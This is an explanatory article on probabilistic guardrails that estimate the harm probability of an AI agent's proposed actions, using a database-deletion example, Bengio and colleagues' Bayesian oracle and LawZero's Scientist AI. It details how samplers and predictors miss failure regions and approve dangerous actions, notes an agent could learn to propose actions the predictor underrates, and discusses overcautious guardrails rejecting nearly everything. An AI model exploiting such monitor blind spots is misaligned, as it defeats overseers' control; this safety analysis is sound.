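# Underestimated harm probabilities in AI guardrails that approve or block actions

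## How a probabilistic guardrail approves or rejects an action

A probabilistic guardrail checks each action an AI system proposes, such as running a command or sending an answer, before the system takes it. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, approves the action if the estimate is no higher than a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Developers cannot test an AI system in advance on every input it will meet, but a guardrail can assess each action as it comes up. No one can compute the probability of harm exactly for a realistic model of the world, so the guardrail has to estimate it from samples or with a neural network. If the estimate is too low, the guardrail can approve a dangerous action.

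### Origins in guaranteed safe AI

The idea belongs to guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Engineers already quantify the risk of failure in safety-critical systems, and the programme would extend that practice to advanced AI. It has three components: a world model, which describes how the world behaves and may consist of competing hypotheses; a safety specification, which states which outcomes are unacceptable; and a verifier, which checks whether an action would violate the specification. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) adopt this division in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, but they call it an open question whether anyone can carry out the programme.

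Their paper, published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, is mostly about the verifier. The paper's world model is a set of competing models, each weighted by the evidence. Developers need some process that generates data about harm, but they do not have to write a formal rule for what counts as harm. The paper leaves the design of the data-generating process to later work.

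### One decision, step by step

A theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world works. Its prior is its probability before any data are observed. By Bayes' rule, its posterior probability after observing data is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it assigned to those data. Harm is an event H that either happens (H = 1) or does not (H = 0), and every theory assigns a probability to H = 1 for each action in each context. In the simplest case, this probability is a sum over the states that could follow the action. Each term is the state's probability under the theory multiplied by the probability, given by the specification, that the state counts as harmful.

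Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a database that looks unused, and there are two theories about it. Under theory A, nothing depends on the database, and deleting it causes harm with probability 0.000001. Under theory B, a live billing system still reads from it, and the probability of harm is 0.9. The theories have equal priors, but the access logs and documentation are 999 times as probable under A as under B, so the posterior is 0.999 for A and 0.001 for B. The threshold, C, is 0.0001.

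The guardrail multiplies each theory's harm probability by its posterior and adds the results:

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0009

This average, the posterior predictive harm probability, is nine times C, so the guardrail rejects the deletion. Theory B has a thousandth of the posterior probability but accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the estimated risk.

What happens after a rejection depends on the design. In the experiments of Bengio and colleagues, the agent had to choose among the remaining actions, and the episode ended if the guardrail had rejected them all. The choice of C also matters because it limits the risk of each action, not of a whole run. Bengio and colleagues note that a harm probability of 0.1 per action, repeated over 25 actions, gives about a 93 per cent chance of at least one harm. With C at 0.0001, the risk accumulates far more slowly, but about 7,000 approvals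 at that limit would still bring the chance of at least one harm to one half, if the risks are independent.

Instead of computing the exact average, a guardrail can estimate it with a sampler, which draws theories in proportion to their posteriors and averages their harm probabilities. If B is never drawn, every draw is A and the estimate is 0.000001. This is a hundredth of C, so the guardrail approves the deletion. The output would be the same if B did not exist.

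A false approval lets through an action whose harm probability is above the threshold, as in the deletion example. A false rejection blocks an action whose harm probability is below the threshold. If B's posterior were lowered to 0.00001, the exact average would fall to about 0.00001, a tenth of C, and the deletion should pass. But a sampler that happened to draw B once in a thousand draws would report about 0.0009 and block it. Both terms are defined by the exact average because nobody deciding on the deletion knows which theory is true.

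### Four quantities that all go by "the harm probability"

The example already contains several different numbers that people might call the probability of harm, and a working guardrail adds another.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability under the true theory | The way the world actually works; unknown | 0.000001 if A is true, 0.9 if B is true |
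| Exact posterior predictive | All theories, weighted by posterior | About 0.0009 |
| Sampled estimate | The theories that the sampler drew | 0.000001 if it never drew B |
| Network output | A neural network trained to imitate the average | Near 0.000001 if its training targets left B out |

Even an exact average can differ from the true theory's harm probability, because the data have not settled which theory is right. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though no one knows which. A vote works well if the majority agrees with that member. If the correct member is alone in predicting harm, the vote can dilute the warning until it no longer affects the decision. If B's posterior were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the average would drop to about 0.00009, just under C. The guardrail would then approve the deletion even though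 it had calculated the average correctly, and if B is true, the harm is close to certain. Pessimistic guardrails address this problem by using the highest harm probability among the plausible theories.

More data usually help identify the true theory, but not always. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the true theory has a prior above zero, its posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate. An agent that acts and learns as it goes does not produce such data. Some theories also agree on everything observed so far. The 2024 paper gives the example of "harm has occurred" and "harm is recorded as having occurred". No observation favours either theory while the recording works, and their predictions differ only when someone or something tampers with the record.

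The sampled estimate differs from the exact average because there are far too many theories to evaluate each one. A sampler evaluates a few and uses them to represent the rest. It can miss a failure region, meaning a set of theories or circumstances in which the action does harm, either by chance or because its method of proposing candidates never reaches that region.

Sampling afresh for every action is also slow, so developers would like to train a network to produce the answer in one step. Bengio and colleagues expect this technique, called amortized inference, to make the calculation practical, but it adds another source of error. A network that learns from samples without B will reproduce the omission, and it can make errors of its own on inputs unlike its training data. The last open problem the paper lists is how to correct conservatively for the predictor's dangerous errors and how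 to keep an agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

The most developed plan for such a guardrail comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the oracle paper, launched in June 2025. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to its work. The money will go towards a Berlin office and dedicated computing capacity in Canada, according to Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero has no product yet. It plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, and their first job will be to guard other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* from November 2026.

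*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind a design called Scientist AI. The design's central component, the Predictor, is a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. The hope is that this removes any incentive to bias its estimates of harm. A scaffold, made of ordinary code that people can audit, handles any actions and uses the Predictor as a guardrail before releasing anything.

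The paper distinguishes the true distribution of events from the posterior given the dataset. The Predictor is trained to approximate the posterior. It can answer a question directly or by averaging over sampled explanations. To produce those explanations, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a small set of statements that might be relevant, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. The network's errors therefore affect the sampled average as well as the direct answer. In the deletion example, the averaged estimate would depend on whether the Explainer ever proposed the statement "a billing system reads from this database".

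The guardrail compares the predicted probability of H if the scaffold releases an output with the predicted probability of H if it abstains, rather than applying a fixed threshold to the harm probability. It makes this comparison in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

rise = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

A negative difference counts as zero. If the rise reaches a limit, α, the guardrail withholds the output, which can trigger a safe fallback.

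If doing nothing has a harm probability of 0.000001, the exact average gives a rise of about 6.8 for the deletion. An α of 4.6 allows roughly a hundredfold increase, which would correspond to C at this baseline, so the guardrail would block the deletion. At other baselines, the two rules can give different results. An action that raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.011 passes the α rule because the rise is only about 0.1, even though both probabilities are far above C. Going from a billionth to a millionth is a rise of 6.9, so an action that does this fails despite ending far below C. Only the risk an output adds counts against it under the α rule. That is reasonable where doing nothing is safe, but Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

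The change of scale does not help when the guardrail misses a theory. Without B, the estimated danger of the deletion is the same as that of doing nothing, so the rise is zero and the guardrail approves the deletion for any positive α.

The 2026 paper defines this kind of mistake relative to a level ρ, say 0.0005. The Predictor fails at that level if it reports a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, and there is a mirror-image condition near 1. Reporting 0.000001 for the deletion, where the posterior gives 0.0009, is such a failure. The paper proves that the share of deployment queries with these failures shrinks to zero with enough training. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those queries, which is most of what one would want proved. The paper also acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still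 be overconfident on rare queries.

Their main safety theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to make some large harm possible. They argue that such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by accident. In their example of a mental-health chatbot, seriously harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

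A single error can be enough to delete the wrong database. The paper puts harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute" outside its scope, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats the exclusion for one-off honest mistakes. For these, the authors recommend conservative margins and abstention when uncertainty is large. A margin works if the error is small compared with the threshold. In the example, the estimate is too low by about 0.0009, which is nine times the threshold C, so a margin wide enough to cover the error would reject every action, including the harmless ones. The guardrail can abstain only if there is some sign of uncertainty, and a sampler that has drawn A every time gives none. The paper lists as future work an explicit estimator of the Predictor's error, which would let the guardrail tighten its limit where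 the estimate is least reliable.

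## Why a wrong approval costs more than a wrong rejection

The deletion example took C = 0.0001 as given. In practice, someone has to choose C, and the right choice depends on how valuable the action is and how severe the harm would be.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose an action brings a benefit b whether or not harm follows, and the harm costs L. If the probability of harm is p, approving the action is worth b − pL on average. Rejecting it is worth zero, because nothing changes. Approval is the better choice as long as pL is smaller than b, so the threshold is

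C = b / L

Setting C at 0.0001 therefore amounts to saying that the harm is 10,000 times as large as the benefit.

This is a simple case of a rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which derives the threshold for any yes-or-no decision in which the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Elkan warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline, such as the state of affairs before the decision. A developer who assigns a cost of L to approving a harmful action and a benefit of L to blocking it counts the same harm twice and gets a threshold half as high as it should be.

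Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 per cent. For a $10,000 payment the threshold is about 2 per cent, so the bank should refuse it even if it is 97 per cent likely to be legitimate.

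A guardrail that uses the same C for every action cannot make this adjustment. A limit that suits deleting a database is too loose for an action that could do a thousand times more damage and too strict for renaming a file.

### What each error costs

A false rejection loses b − pL on average, which is never more than b. A false approval loses pL − b, which can come close to L. The losses below assume L = 10,000b.

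| Exact harm probability | Right decision | Average loss from the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve | b |
| 0.00005 | Approve | 0.5b |
| 0.0002 | Reject | b |
| 0.0009 (the deletion) | Reject | 8b |
| 0.9 (the deletion, if theory B is true) | Reject | 8,999b |

Wrong approvals and wrong rejections are about equally bad when the true harm probability is close to the threshold C. A wrong approval can be much worse because the probability can be almost 1 above C but at most 0.0001 below it. An underestimate that gets an action approved therefore does little damage if the true probability is just above C, but a great deal if it is far above.

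The deletion falls between these extremes. Approving it yields a benefit of b but about 9b in expected harm, a net loss of about 8b. If the sampler never drew theory B, the guardrail instead calculates a net gain of 0.99b. Wrongly rejecting a safe deletion loses about b.

Because a wrong approval costs much more than a wrong rejection, it makes sense to accept many wrong rejections to prevent a few wrong approvals. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives an example where wrongly blocking an action costs 1 unit and missing a regulatory violation costs 100. Raising the share of wrongly blocked actions from 1 to 5 per cent would then lower the total cost if it prevented more than one violation in every 2,500 actions.

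L should also include the future benefits that the harm would prevent. If an accident would shut down a system that was about to perform 10,000 more useful actions, losing those actions adds 10,000b to L, on top of the damage itself.

### How risk builds up over many approvals

A single approval at 0.0009 will almost certainly turn out well. But if a guardrail approves N actions, each with an independent harm probability p, the chance of at least one harm is

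1 − (1 − p)^N

If each approval has a 0.0009 probability of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in a thousand independent approvals is about 59 per cent. With the guardrail's estimate of 0.000001, the chance is 0.1 per cent. An operator relying on that estimate would expect a deployment without harm when harm was more likely than not.

Real approvals are often not independent. Suppose the thousand deletions all depend on a single fact, such as whether a billing system still reads from any of a company's old databases. The chance of at least one harm is then only about 0.2 per cent, but if the system does still read from them, about 900 of the deletions will do damage. The expected number of harms is 0.9, the same as for independent approvals, but the harms would come all at once instead of one at a time.

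A shared cause makes a harm that requires several successful steps more likely than it would be if the steps were independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step task in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt succeeds. If the factor is present with probability 0.01, the agent completes the task with probability 0.01. Multiplying the two steps' success rates as if they were independent would give 0.0001.

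They mainly examine what can be inferred about a long series of attempts from tests in which the agent never succeeded. For example, an agent might fail all ten trials at each of the four steps in a dangerous task. If the trials represent real use and every failure sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5 per cent confident that its risk of completing the task is at most 1 per cent over up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that limit holds for only 10 attempts.

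### Limiting the risk of a whole deployment

A limit C on each action's probability of harm limits the total risk only if the number of actions is also limited. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of N approved actions causes harm is at most N × C, whether or not the harms are independent. If C is 0.0001, this bound reaches 1 after 10,000 approvals and no longer limits the total risk.

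With a risk budget, the developer first decides how much risk the whole deployment may carry, and each approval then uses up some of it. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), which credits the idea of risk allocation to Ono and Williams, compares allocating risk to dividing up any other limited resource. With a budget of 1 per cent for a thousand approvals, an equal share is 0.00001, a tenth of C. But the shares need not be equal. The deletion would use 9 per cent of the budget by itself, which might be acceptable if the deletion were valuable enough.

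In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) apply such a budget to agents that learn by trial and error. If an action would exceed the limit for its step, a backup policy trained for safety takes over. For a run of fixed length, they divide the budget equally among the steps. For a run with no fixed end, the limits have to shrink so that their sum stays within the budget. If the first limit is 0.005 and each one after it is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 1 per cent, but by the twentieth step the limit is about one in 100 million. A permanent deployment would soon have almost no budget left. Renewing the budget every month would avoid this but would bound only the risk per month.

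The guardrail also has to keep track of how much risk the agent has already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that checks which look only at the current step can approve two actions whose combined risk exceeds the limit. They also prove that any check that always enforces a limit on total risk will sometimes interfere with an agent that would have stayed within it. For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room offers a safe option and a fatal one, and the total risk must not exceed one half. An agent that would choose the fatal option in only one room is within the limit, while one that would choose it in both is certain to fail. The check has information only about the room the agent has entered, so it cannot tell the two agents apart.

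In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues separate the limit on each release, α, from a limit on the whole deployment. They acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest a fixed share per release or a running budget, but leave the details to future work.

A budget can't reliably limit risk if the estimates counted against it are too low. If the guardrail records a harm probability of 0.000001 for each of a thousand deletions, together they use a tenth of a 1 per cent budget. Their actual probabilities add up to 0.9, which is 90 times the whole budget.

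Calibrating on complete runs avoids relying on these step-by-step estimates. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) chooses its threshold from the losses in past runs, assuming that the next run will be statistically interchangeable with them. But this kind of method needs a long record to guarantee that harm is rare. Even if every past run was harmless, it needs at least 99 of them to guarantee an average risk of 1 per cent, and at least 9,999 to guarantee 0.01 per cent.

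### What feedback can correct

A guardrail's developers learn little from experience about its false rejections, because a blocked action has no outcome. Lenders likewise never find out whether an applicant they refused would have defaulted. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this example to explain the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines whether anyone observes the result. The paper's remedy is to combine data from decision-makers with different rules, since one lender may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. Applying this remedy to a guardrail would mean letting another system take the actions that the guardrail blocks. Running blocked actions in a simulation is safer, but the simulation may leave out the same billing system that the sampler missed.

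False approvals produce data, but usually too late. To rule out a harm probability of 0.0009 with 95 per cent confidence by watching what happens after independent approvals, a developer needs about 3,300 approvals without a single harm. If the probability really is 0.0009, the expected number of harms across those approvals is three, for a loss of 30,000b against about 3,300b in benefits. The probability may also change while the developer is measuring it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that harmful actions by AI agents are rare and that attackers try to make past estimates useless.

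Until an approval causes harm, feedback can favour loosening the guardrail even when it is already too lenient. People notice when it blocks their work, and they may well complain. If each approval has a 0.0009 probability of causing harm, there is a 91 per cent chance that the first hundred will all be harmless, yet such a run looks like evidence that the threshold is too strict.

Some harms leave no opportunity to learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. The usual goal is for the average loss per decision to fall towards zero, which a learner can achieve while still making very harmful mistakes. They set a stricter goal, that the agent's total probability of catastrophe should approach that of a human mentor it can ask for help. The agent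 observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was, although close calls may give some warning.

They prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, both the extra risk and the rate of asking can fall to zero. The method judges whether a situation is familiar by its distance from earlier ones, so the agent could ask even when a sampler had found no danger. But the billing system's database might look just like a hundred others that the agent deleted safely. In that case the similarity assumption fails, and the agent would have no reason to ask.

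### When blocking is the dangerous choice

The derivation of C assumed that rejecting an action does no harm beyond losing its benefit. In medicine and emergencies, this is often untrue. If rejecting the action has its own probability q of causing a harm of the same size, L, approving is better when p is below C + q.

Suppose an AI system proposes a drug that has a 2 per cent chance of killing a patient who has a 30 per cent chance of dying without it. A guardrail with its threshold C at 0.0001 blocks the drug, although the correct threshold is just over 0.3. With L at 10,000b, this false rejection loses about 2,800b, which reverses the asymmetry between wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

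The Scientist AI rule can handle this case, because it compares releasing an output with withholding it. If H means that the patient dies, the drug lowers the probability of H, so the rise counts as zero and the guardrail lets the proposal through. But if H covers only deaths caused by the system's advice, the drug raises that probability from almost nothing to 2 per cent, and the guardrail will probably block the proposal. Bengio and colleagues say that their framework assumes a setting where "withholding is the conservative option". They say that a guardrail controlling an agent's actions must have a cautious default to fall back on. Finding one can be hard, because some situations continue to change when every action is blocked. A plane, for example, keeps moving even if its autopilot rejects every manoeuvre.

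In some decisions, neither option is a safe default because the two possible errors are similarly bad. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard order of offers or leave it. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence and β to wrongly taking it out, so the threshold for keeping it is 1/(1 + β). As β rises from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.1.

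The harm from doing nothing can also depend on the situation. *PRISM* (2026) derives a rule for when an assistant should offer unrequested help, based partly on the probability that the user needs it. If missing a real need is nine times as bad as an unwanted interruption, and the user certainly needs help, the assistant should offer it when the chance that the user will accept is above 10 per cent. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the user needs help, that threshold rises to 53 per cent.

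A sampler can miss the harm caused by inaction as well as the harm caused by an action. If it never draws the cases in which the patient dies untreated, the estimate of q is too low and the guardrail blocks the drug. So the most harmful error is to underestimate the harm of whichever option the guardrail chooses. That error is usually a wrong approval, but only because doing nothing is usually safe.

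### The case against too much caution

Even where doing nothing is safe, the large loss from a false approval does not justify blocking everything. Suppose some proposals are like the deletion, losing 8b on average, and all the others are harmless and worth b. Approving everything is better than rejecting everything as long as fewer than one proposal in nine is like the deletion. A guardrail is useful when it tells the two kinds apart, and a very strict one may barely do so. In the oracle paper, the most cautious guardrails rejected almost every action and earned little reward. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

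Sending doubtful actions to a person instead of blocking them makes each false alarm less disruptive, but it takes up the person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the number of referred actions grows, so the best threshold for referral depends on the reviewer's workload. Lowering the threshold past a certain point makes the whole system less safe. If the extra referrals meant that the reviewer caught 80 per cent of dangerous actions instead of 95, the share missed would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

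## Why a sampler that misses a failure region reports too little risk

In the deletion example, a sampler that never draws theory B estimates the harm probability at 0.000001 instead of about 0.0009. This can happen for two reasons, and the output is the same in both cases. The sampler may be able to draw B but not have done so yet, in which case more draws will eventually correct the estimate. Or its method may be unable to produce B, so more draws won't help.

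### Bad luck in 500 draws

Suppose the sampler draws 500 theories. Each draw has a 0.999 chance of being A, so the chance that all 500 are A is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent.

| Draws of B | Probability | Estimate | Compared with the exact average | Decision at C = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.000001 | 900 times too low | Approve |
| 1 | 30% | 0.0018 | Twice too high | Reject |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0036 | 4 times too high | Reject |
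| 3 or more | 1% | 0.0054 or more | At least 6 times too high | Reject |

A run of 500 draws gives an estimate of 0.000001 if none of them is B and 0.0018 if one is, so no run can come close to the exact average. By far the most common estimate is 0.000001, which makes the deletion look safe.

Yet the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many runs equals the exact value. Runs with no draw of B contribute almost nothing to that average. Runs with one draw contribute 0.30 × 0.0018, or about 0.00055, and runs with two or more draws contribute the other 0.00035. Averaging thousands of runs would therefore give 0.0009, but a guardrail acts on the result of a single run.

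The estimates are skewed because an estimated probability cannot fall below zero. A low estimate here can therefore be wrong by at most 0.0009, while a high one can be wrong by several times as much. Low estimates have to be more frequent for the errors to cancel on average. Rarer failures make the skew worse. If B's posterior were 0.0001, 95 per cent of runs would miss it, and a run that drew it once would give an estimate about 20 times too high.

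A sampler can also simulate what happens after the action and count how often harm occurs. In the deletion example, 500 such simulations would include no harm about 64 per cent of the time, and the estimate would then be exactly zero. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, point out that zero is the most likely result of this method for any rare event unless the number of draws is huge. They measure the difficulty by the relative error, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the average of n simulations of an event with probability p, it is

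relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

When p is 0.0009, an estimate from 500 simulations has a relative error of about 1.5, so the typical error is larger than p itself. Reducing the relative error to 0.1 would take about 110,000 simulations.

More draws solve this problem. A sampler that draws theories needs about 700 draws for a 50 per cent chance of including B and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. With 50,000 draws, it would include B about 50 times, and its estimates would be too high nearly as often as too low.

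But a run without B gives no sign that more draws are needed. All 500 draws are A and have the same harm probability, so their variance is zero. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, therefore has no width. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) similarly warns that the common approximate formulas do not work in clinical studies when no patient has had an adverse event.

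### Regions the sampler cannot reach

In the Scientist AI design, B has no chance of being drawn if the Explainer never proposes it. Other samplers can miss B for different reasons. For example, a sampler that moves between theories by changing one detail at a time may stay close to A because every theory on the way to B is extremely improbable.

The size of the resulting error depends on how much of the posterior the sampler misses. Let m be the total posterior of the theories it cannot reach, h₁ the average harm probability of the theories it can reach, and h₂ that of the theories it cannot. Then

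exact average = (1 − m) × h₁ + m × h₂

If the sampler keeps the original weights, its estimate converges to the first term, and the error is m × h₂, the whole contribution of the missed theories. Many samplers instead rescale the weights of the reachable theories to add up to 1. Their estimate converges to h₁, and the error is m × (h₂ − h₁). For the deletion, m is 0.001 and h₂ is 0.9, so the estimate is too low by about 0.0009 in both cases.

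Rescaling can make the estimate too high if the missed theories are safer than the others, but only slightly. The exact average is at least (1 − m) × h₁, so the estimate is at most 1/(1 − m) times that average. If a sampler misses a thousandth of the posterior, its estimate can be at most about 0.1 per cent too high, whereas in the deletion example it is 900 times too low.

To be sure that the missed theories contribute less than C, a developer would have to know that the sampler can reach more than 99.99 per cent of the posterior. That is hard to establish because the sampler has never produced the missing theories. Some methods avoid the problem by counting the unexplored share as harmful, or by mixing in draws from a broad distribution that can produce any theory.

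Extra draws can make matters worse by making the wrong answer look more certain. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so a hundred times as many draws give an interval a tenth as wide, still centred on the wrong value. More efficient sampling has the same limitation. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (Tabarraei, 2026) studies a quantum algorithm for estimating how often a structure fails. In principle, the computation needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in ordinary sampling. But the algorithm operates on a precomputed list of scenarios, each marked safe or failed. If the list omits a way for the structure to fail, the algorithm will converge faster on an estimate that also omits it.

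### An example where half the risk disappears

Importance sampling is the standard way to avoid wasting draws on safe cases. The sampler draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each draw to correct for how much more often it now occurs. This works well if the new distribution covers all the important failures. Bai and colleagues give a simple example of a distribution that does not.

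A quantity follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The system fails if the quantity is at least 1 or at most −1.01. Both failure regions are about four standard deviations from the centre, with probabilities of about 0.000032 and 0.000027. The importance sampler moves the centre of the curve to 1, the most likely point of failure, so half of its draws land in the upper region. The lower region is more than eight standard deviations from the new centre, so each draw has a chance of about 4.4 × 10^−16 of landing there.

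A run of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss the lower region. The sampler will then estimate a failure probability of about 0.000032, which is 46 per cent below the total of about 0.000058.

The sampler can in principle reach the lower region, and its estimator is unbiased, but at a million draws per second the first hit would take about 70 years on average. To make up for its rarity, that draw would have a weight of at least 30 billion. A run of 1,000 draws that included it would estimate the failure probability at more than 30 million, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The estimator is unbiased only because its expected value includes these absurd estimates, which nobody will ever obtain.

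Bai and colleagues also tested a random walk of ten steps that fails if it strays too far in either direction. They aimed one sampler at the upper side only and another at both sides, and took 10,000 draws from each. Across six noise levels, the one-sided sampler's estimates of the failure probability were between 47 and 52 per cent of the two-sided sampler's. At the highest noise level, the one-sided sampler gave an estimate that was too low, 0.000318, with a margin of error of 0.000018, or about 6 per cent of the estimate. The two-sided sampler gave 0.000615, with a margin of 0.000047, or about 8 per cent.

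They argue that an error of this size may be acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. That is reasonable for most guardrail decisions. Halving the estimate changes the decision only if the exact harm probability is between C and 2C, where a wrong approval loses at most b on average. The deletion is much worse because B accounts for nearly all the risk, whereas in the bell-curve example the sampler found the larger of the two failure regions.

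### When a missed region hardly matters

Bai and colleagues argue mainly that samplers often do not need to find every failure region. They trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and estimated how often random noise would make it misread an image. The network could fail in so many separate ways that finding the first 100 took a week of computing. Yet a sampler aimed only at the most likely failure gave nearly the same estimates as samplers aimed at 20 or 40. The estimates also agreed with those from 10 million ordinary draws wherever a comparison was possible.

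One reason is that almost 1 per cent of the sampler's draws landed outside the region around its target, where about a fifth of the failure probability lay. However, at three of the four noise levels, its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 87 to 89 per cent of the time.

They also prove more generally that if one point of failure is more likely than all the others, the share of the risk that lies elsewhere shrinks towards zero as failures become rarer. A sampler aimed at that point becomes accurate, provided the number of draws stays moderate. The developer has to find the most likely failure first. The proof applies to distributions with thin tails, such as the bell curve.

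That last condition is the difficult one for a guardrail. Suppose the sampler finds that deleting the database might break an old report, with probability 0.00001, but misses the billing system, a failure region that carries 90 times the risk. Drawing more samples around the old report would never reveal this. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that, for a given problem and number of draws, it can be hard to tell whether the neglected regions matter, and they call for methods to detect such underestimates.

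### What a clean run shows

A run with no observed harm does say something about the risk. If the harm probability is p, the chance that n independent simulations are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

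p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* To show why doctors need it, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published reports of keyhole surgery on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the reports recorded a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the report.

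If 500 simulations produce no harm, the upper limit on the harm probability is still 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times C. The same rule applies to draws of theories. If 500 draws include no dangerous theory, such theories could still have up to 0.6 per cent of the posterior probability, and B has only 0.1 per cent.

| Clean draws | 95% upper limit | Chance that this many draws would miss B |
|---|---|---|
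| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, equal to C | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Showing that a harm probability is no higher than 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 independent draws from the right distribution, without a single failure.

### Comparing the threshold with the estimate or with the limit

Much of the danger in the deletion example arises because the guardrail compares C with the estimate instead of the upper limit. After 500 draws without B, the estimate is a hundredth of C but the upper limit is 60 times C, so a guardrail that used the upper limit would reject the deletion or draw more samples.

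*The First Positive* describes the same mistake in medical testing. A test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000 has given no false positives in 13,000 trials. That record is consistent with a false-positive rate of zero, which would mean that everyone who tests positive has the condition. It is also consistent with a rate of 1 in 13,000, which would mean that only 4.9 per cent of them do.

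A guardrail's loss from relying on the estimate depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose it approves any action that causes no harm in 500 simulations, and L is 10,000b as before. An action with a 2 per cent harm probability would lose 199b on average if approved, but its chance of passing is only about 1 in 24,000. An action with a harm probability of 0.00015 will nearly always pass, but it loses only 0.5b on average. The average loss per proposal is greatest at a harm probability of about 0.002, which produces about one expected harm in 500 simulations. Such an action passes about a third of the time, so the average loss per proposal is about 7b. Requiring 30,000 simulations without harm lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.006b.

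However, a guardrail that uses the upper limit can't approve any action based on a small sample. With 500 draws, the limit is never below 0.6 per cent, so the guardrail would reject even renaming a file.

One solution is to use prior knowledge, such as the fact that renaming a file is almost always harmless. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such knowledge and the full posterior distribution, and warns that using 95 per cent limits in later decisions can backfire. The result then depends heavily on the choice of prior. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that the rule of three agrees with a Bayesian calculation whose prior treats every harm probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 500 clean simulations give an expected harm probability of 1/502, about 20 times C, and only an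 even chance that the next 500 will also be clean.

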